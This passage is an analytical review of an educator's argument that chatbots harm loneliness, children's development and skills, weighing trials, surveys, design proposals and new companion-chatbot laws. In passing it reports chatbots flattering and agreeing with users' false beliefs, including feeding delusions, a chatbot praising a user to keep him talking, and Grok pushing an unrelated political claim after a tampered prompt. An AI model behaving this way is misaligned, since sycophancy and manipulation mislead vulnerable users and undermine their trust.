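Stein told Rutt that research by OpenAI and MIT had already shown that long use of chatbots makes people lonelier, but the trial does not show this. He compared the research to a tobacco company's announcement that its cigarettes cause cancer.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They did not randomize chatting time, which averaged 5.3 minutes a day and reached about 28 minutes for the heaviest user.

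Stein relies on the results for time spent chatting. Participants who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is a correlation, so the chatbot may have made people lonelier, or people having a bad month may have talked to it more. The link with loneliness was also small, with a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4.

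The randomized part of the trial gives Stein's argument little support. For the same amount of use, people who talked to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although these advantages faded with heavy use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. These comparisons are imperfect because voice users chatted longer, which the researchers had to adjust for. Fang and colleagues conclude that a more humanlike design does not necessarily lead to worse outcomes, whereas Stein puts much of the blame on humanlike design. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none. The average participant was 40, so the trial provides little evidence about children.

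Other trials did include people without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks, and found no significant difference in their social lives. De Freitas summarizes several more favourable results:

- Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief came back each day for a week but did not build up.
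- In a six-week study, college students with a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students without one, and felt more connected to their university.
- In a survey of Replika users, 3% said that the app had helped to keep them from suicide.

The suicide figure rests on users' own accounts, but the benefit would be very large if even some of them are right. In another trial, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped. For Stein this is the most encouraging of the experiments, because it suggests an ordinary stranger can offer something that a very supportive chatbot does not.

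None of these experiments lasted longer than six weeks, but Stein is worried about effects over years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. As Stein's argument predicts, those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to report lower well-being. But the researchers measured time with people only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots reduced that time or whether people turned to chatbots because they already lacked company. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, and the estimated indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

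Loneliness scores may also leave out part of what concerns Stein. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", companion users who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. Other users feel worse about needing a chatbot at all, such as a participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) who was sad to be venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else.

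The largest recent survey is consistent with both explanations. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led young people to befriend AI, the AI friendship affected their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people have evidently not replaced their friends with AI.

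One survey finding fits Stein's emphasis on elders. Young people who had none of the kinds of friendship the survey covered were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers accounted for age, country and the quality of the relationship with parents.

### "AI psychosis" and mirror neurons

"AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases in which people develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. One man left his family, convinced that his chatbot had helped him discover the secrets of the universe. According to the Center for Humane Technology, Stein has analysed dozens of such cases by reading transcripts and interviewing the people involved. This method can show how a delusion grew from one message to the next, but not how common the problem is, because Stein looked at people who had already come to harm.

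David Sacks, whom the Center describes as the White House's AI czar, has called the alarm a "moral panic", compared it to earlier fears about social media, and suggested that people with existing troubles had found a new outlet for them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of the 800 million it then reported, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure harm from chatbots. Danish psychiatrists who searched the records of about 54,000 patients found a few dozen whose chatbot use may have harmed them, in some cases by feeding a delusion. Doctors tend not to ask about chatbots, so the true number could be higher. Sacks is right that nobody has shown an epidemic, but a chatbot can still make an existing illness worse.

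Stein proposes that chatbots can bring on psychosis-like states in people who have never had them. When two people talk, each keeps guessing at the other's feelings and checking the guess against a face or a tone of voice, which Stein attributes to mirror neurons. A chatbot has no feelings to check, and he thinks hours of daily guessing dysregulate the system that keeps a person in touch with reality.

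Stein offers his idea about mirror neurons as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weak. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers in Parma discovered them in macaques in the early 1990s, and some scientists soon credited them with empathy, language and the understanding of other minds. Critics such as Gregory Hickok disputed this. Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed the research and concluded that mirror neurons help people recognize and copy movements, but found little evidence that they help people infer what others intend. Brain imaging studies mostly link that ability to other regions. Studies of mirror activity in schizophrenia have given mixed results, and someone reading text on a screen sees no movements to mirror.

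He also told the Center that nobody can be right or wrong about a language model's internal state "because there is no internal state". Taken literally, this is false. As a model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the conversation so far. Researchers can read some of this information and alter it to change the model's answers. Stein presumably means that a model has no feelings, so it feels no pride when it writes "I'm proud of you". Many researchers would agree, but the question is open, and knowing that a model computes does not settle it. Stein needs only the safer claim that a chatbot's expressions of feeling are poor evidence of feeling, since companies can train it to produce them.

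A simpler explanation of the delusions, without mirror neurons, is that chatbots tend to echo what users believe, even when it is untrue, as research cited by Fang and colleagues shows. If someone tells his friends that he has discovered a new physics, they will eventually express doubt. A chatbot may keep agreeing with him for hours, and if he has come to trust it more than his friends, he will give their doubts less weight.

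## Why Stein sees a risk to civilization, and what Stein proposes

Stein thinks machines could disrupt enough childhoods to bring down a civilization. This is a much larger claim than that chatbots harm some of their users, since societies have survived a great deal of individual misery. He reasons as follows:

1. A society lasts only if each generation inherits the skills, trust and sense of purpose that keep it going.
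2. Children inherit these through years of joint attention with people who hold teacherly authority, meaning real skill that the child recognizes.
3. Systems built for engagement are taking those people's place.
4. The damage shows only once a generation has grown up, when it may be too late to repair.

In *The Personhood Conferral Problem* (2024), Stein draws on research by the psychologist Michael Tomasello for the second premise. This research suggests that human culture works like a ratchet, because children learn what earlier generations worked out and then add to it. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but they build far less on what they learn.

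### The four parts of the metacrisis

Stein's account of the first premise starts with someone lost in the woods. Losing the map is a crisis. If the walker then panics, decides that camp must be over there and runs until exhausted, the worse problem is in the walker's head. Stein calls the equivalent for a whole society the metacrisis, and divides it into four parts, each with its own question:

- Sense-making (what is the case?): experts and ordinary people struggle to work out what is true.
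- Capability (how can it be done?): too few people can do the work that keeps society running.
- Legitimacy (who should do it?): people stop accepting the authority of those in charge.
- Meaning (why do it?): people see no purpose in their lives or in the common project.

The model comes from Habermas's *Legitimation Crisis*, which argued in the 1970s that welfare states could manage their economies and still lose their citizens' loyalty and motivation. Stein extends the model to civilization as a whole and treats all four parts as failures of education.

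Stein gives the example of nuclear power on The Great Simplification (2025). A country that ruins its schools will eventually have nobody who can run its reactors. The country also needs people who want the job and a public that trusts those people, so the parts of the metacrisis can make each other worse.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. In the 2000s the United States found that it could no longer make Fogbank, the code name for a material used in its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers eventually worked out how to make it again, after a long delay and millions of dollars in spending. So skills can disappear when nobody passes them on, but a society that is otherwise working can recover them. Stein's argument depends on many such failures happening at once, including among the people who would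 do the repairs.

### What Stein means by "speciation"

Stein was worried about this before chatbots were popular. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, he recorded *The Future of Education and Civilization*, an episode of the Deep Transformation podcast, and discussed the possibility that a generation would be raised by something non-human for the first time. He now describes a tipping point at which most children's relationships with machines matter more to them than their relationships with parents or friends, and he thinks society would take a while to notice.

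He calls the possible result a "speciation event", meaning that people raised mainly by machines might not recognize themselves as the same kind of being as their ancestors, or as people raised mainly by humans. He does not mean it in the biological sense, which is roughly that the two groups could no longer have children together. Stein compares this to Habermas's objection to genetic engineering, that parents who design a child change the child's standing among other people without consent.

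The division could be between rich and poor. Rutt suggested that children from troubled families would be the most vulnerable, and Stein agreed. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early learning, warned on a University of Chicago podcast that human connection could become "a luxury good", with responsive machines as the substitute for people who can't afford it. Suskind also thinks AI could help close gaps in opportunity.

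"Speciation" is a misleading word for a severe gap in upbringing. Such a gap would still be bad, but it might be partly reversible, unlike a biological split. There is little sign yet that machines are replacing people on the scale the third premise requires, since nearly all the young people in Gallup's survey had a strong in-person friendship.

Stein compares the delay in the fourth premise to the aftermath of Chernobyl, when a radioactive tomato looked like any other. But people could test the tomatoes with a Geiger counter. Researchers in Romania could see the effects of orphanages while the children were still small. If machines were doing comparable harm, studies of young children's speech, play and attachment should therefore detect it long before the children turned 18. Someone would have to run those studies, and they would still miss harm that appears only in adulthood.

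### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Stein lists several more immediate risks on The Jim Rutt Show. One, which he calls cognitive diminishment, has two forms. A programmer with decades of experience who hands the work to a chatbot may get rusty, whereas a beginner who does the same may never learn to program. Both can produce working code with the tool, so the difference appears only when it is taken away. Stein applies the same test of removing the tool to weight training and the exoskeleton, and researchers have run versions of it.

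Stein often cites satellite navigation, and says that relying on it changes the brain so much that a person would have to rebuild the lost skill. Some evidence supports him, but it is limited. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most since the first test. Thirteen people is a small sample, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use GPS, so the study cannot establish that GPS caused the decline.

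Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

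Trials with students give better evidence, because the researchers decided who got the tool. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 to some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students during maths practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students with only their books and notes. In the exam, without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

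A third group in the same trial used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answers. These students scored 127% higher in practice than those who practised without AI, but about the same in the exam, which suggests that the hints prevented the harm but did not improve learning.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without the assistant, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Developers who had asked the assistant to explain things generally did better than those who had let it write the code.

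Other trials found real gains:

- Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-run physics class for 194 Harvard students. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, although the test came straight after the lesson.
- In a 2025 trial by Google and the education company Eedi, 165 British secondary school students got help from either a human tutor or an AI whose messages a human tutor checked. Students helped by the AI then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for those helped by the human alone.
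- Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which students used a chatbot together under a teacher's guidance. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students who were not in the programme.

Stein is therefore right about software that does the work for a learner, but not about AI tutoring in general, because a good AI tutor can pass his exoskeleton test. None of these trials measured how years of learning from a machine would affect a child's relationships with adults, which is what he cares about most.

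### Epistemic capture

Stein uses "epistemic capture" to mean relying for one's beliefs on a single source that somebody else controls. Children used to learn about the world from other people and from direct experience. A chatbot that answers every question can replace both, and its owner can change the answers at any time.

Rutt replied that the best models were already more useful than a doctoral student sent to the library for three days. Stein did not dispute their usefulness for that kind of research, and uses them for it himself. But he said that a librarian cannot tell people which questions are worth asking or what would make their lives good, and that he would rather talk to someone he trusts about those things.

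Whoever controls an accurate chatbot can still change what it says. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed quickly because the replies were so strange. A subtler change might have gone unnoticed, especially by a child with no other source to check. Adults, however, can compare answers from several chatbots.

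### Rutt's objections

Rutt's point that people keep giving up old skills applies to Polynesian navigation and stone toolmaking as much as to programming. Stein thinks navigation is comparatively safe to hand over because all animals do it, whereas only humans raise their young through conversation. Caution also makes practical sense because a bad upbringing can affect how someone raises their own children, so it can do more lasting harm than a bad map.

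Competition is a harder problem. Rutt described a "multipolar trap", in which one group gains an advantage from a harmful innovation and the others must copy it or lose. If an artificial Aristotle improved a child's chances of getting into Princeton, he said, ambitious parents everywhere would sign up. Stein agreed that no society can opt out of AI, but he would let adults use it as they like and restrict children's use much more.

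That is a reasonable place to draw the line, because a country can have programmers who use AI all day without giving its six-year-olds artificial companions. But parents competing for university places would still feel pressure to let their children use AI, since each family that holds back puts its own child at a disadvantage. An age limit that applied to every family would reduce that pressure, at least within one country.

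Rutt also thought that cheap open models, which anyone can download and modify, would prevent a few companies from controlling education. A Hasidic community could build a tutor that taught its own traditions, and a group of 100,000 people could easily afford one. Social media tends towards monopoly because people want to be where their friends are, but they have little reason to use the same calculus tutor as their friends.

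Stein replied that this would automate the making of cults, and Rutt had been about to say the same. Sects already run schools and write textbooks, but they need human teachers, who sometimes have doubts or answer a child's question honestly. Software could end that dependence. Stein's position is awkward because some communities would use their own tutors for indoctrination, but leaving the tutors to a few companies would let those companies capture what children believe. He answers that an emotionally manipulative tutor is dangerous whoever owns it, so its design matters more than its ownership.

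### Whether harm to individuals can bring down a civilization

On The Great Simplification, Stein said that Roman aristocrats poisoned themselves with lead in their wine as their civilization fell, an example he called anecdotal. He added that even if the story is untrue, people lose their shared sense of reality when civilizations break down. That loss could be a result of the breakdown rather than its cause.

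The history of Roman lead counts against the inference, because it shows that a harm can reach almost everybody in a society without destroying it. Joseph McConnell and colleagues (2025) used Arctic ice cores to estimate lead pollution from Roman mining and smelting, and calculated that it lowered average IQ across the empire by at least 2.5 to 3 points. The pollution was worst during the *Pax Romana*, the two centuries when the empire was most stable.

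Individual harm would support Stein's conclusion if it were severe, reached most of a generation, and weakened the institutions that could correct it. The small average effects found in research on social media and chatbots do not come close to showing this. But no generation has yet grown up with chatbots, so the research doesn't rule it out either.

### Stein's design rules

Stein's rules for redesigning the technology, which put the Consilience team's idea of axiological design into practice, come mostly from the Rutt interview and the Center for Humane Technology's digest:

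- The software should not pretend to be a person. It should avoid "I" and emotional language, and keep reminding users that it is a machine.
- It should stick to one subject. A maths tutor should refuse to give advice about life.
- Children should not have access to deeply humanlike systems, such as those made for entertainment.
- It should not be addictive, and should always be less engaging than real people.
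- It should serve the user's interests, and its maker should be able to prove this.
- People should give the praise. The software can tell a teacher that a child is doing brilliantly, and the teacher can tell the child.

Stein already applies the first rule when he uses a chatbot, by first telling it to avoid first-person pronouns and emotional language and to talk like a computer. He also thinks a good tool sends people away to do something else. When his brother-in-law asked a chatbot for help installing solar panels, it told him he was one of only a hundred people who had ever asked that question. Stein took this as flattery meant to keep his brother-in-law talking.

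The rule about the user's interests is a response to Facebook, which Stein says experimented on users to make them depressed. That claim exaggerates a real incident. In 2012, researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users without telling them, and those who saw fewer positive posts used about 0.1% fewer positive words in their own. The result doesn't show that anyone became depressed, but the experiment does show why users might want a legal guarantee.

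Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* independently supports the rule about praise. It argues that students cannot work to make an AI tutor proud, because they know that nothing behind the text expects anything of them. University students may know this, but Stein worries that a small child won't. The rule against humanlike design has less support, since the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues did not find that more humanlike features always led to worse outcomes.

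### A tutor for one child, or a network of teachers

Suppose a 12-year-old girl cannot divide fractions. An AI tutor on her tablet finds her mistake, gives her hints and congratulates her when she gets the answer. She learns to do it in 40 minutes, but no other person knows that she was stuck or that she succeeded.

Stein's alternative is the educational hub network. He would turn school buildings into a mixture of library, museum, computer lab, shared workplace and daycare, where people of all ages could teach each other. In the girl's case, the software might work like this:

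1. A short test shows that she can multiply fractions but not divide them.
2. The software finds two other children nearby with the same difficulty.
3. It finds a retired carpenter who has passed a background check and is free on Thursday, and books a room.
4. It suggests that they work out how many three-quarter-foot shelves they can cut from a six-foot board, and tells the carpenter what each child misunderstands.
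5. The children find that the answer is eight, cut the shelves and show them to their parents.

Stein says his proposal needs machine learning, but it should be used to bring people together. Salazar-Gómez and Sarma (2025) likewise argue in *AI in Education* that adding AI to outdated teaching could make its problems worse, and that the classroom must remain a place for human interaction.

The obvious problem is cost. The developers of Sidekick, an AI tutor for a business school course, estimate that the tutor costs about 50 cents per hour of use, according to Western University's *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI in Education*. At that price, 90 hours of tutoring a year would cost $45. A human tutor paid $30 an hour and shared by three children would cost $900 per child, not including the room and the background check. Volunteers would cost less, but a rural area might not have a carpenter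 with time to teach. UNESCO estimates that the world already needs 44 million more teachers by 2030.

A cheaper compromise is to have software advise human tutors while they teach. Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. Children whose tutors had the software were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for those with the lowest-rated tutors. The software cost about $20 per tutor per year. This approach is far less ambitious than Stein's network, but an adult still teaches the child.

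The other rules have drawbacks too. A tutor can be limited to a narrow role without losing much, and Sidekick already works only from the instructor's course materials. But similar limits on a chatbot might deprive a lonely teenager of the only listener available late at night. Age limits would require companies to check everyone's age, including adults who would rather not show identification. The Center for Humane Technology admits that products built this way would be less profitable, so few companies are likely to adopt the rules unless the law requires it.

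### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have adopted some of Stein's ideas, mostly the milder ones. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours during a long one, that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both states also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

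Washington State went further in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. The law restricts techniques that keep minors in an emotional relationship with a chatbot, including excessive praise meant to build attachment and displays of loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. These restrictions are close to Stein's recommendations on addiction and praise. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would forbid companies from having the replacement of social interaction as a design goal and would require a guardian's consent before minors could use emotional companions.

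California came close to an age limit. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred minors from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. None of the three state laws confines a chatbot to one subject or gives its maker a general duty to act in the user's interest.

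Rutt suggested reminding users every ten minutes that they are talking to a bot, but even that might not be enough. Stein describes a Replika user who knew he was talking to a bot but still felt that it supported him more than most people did.
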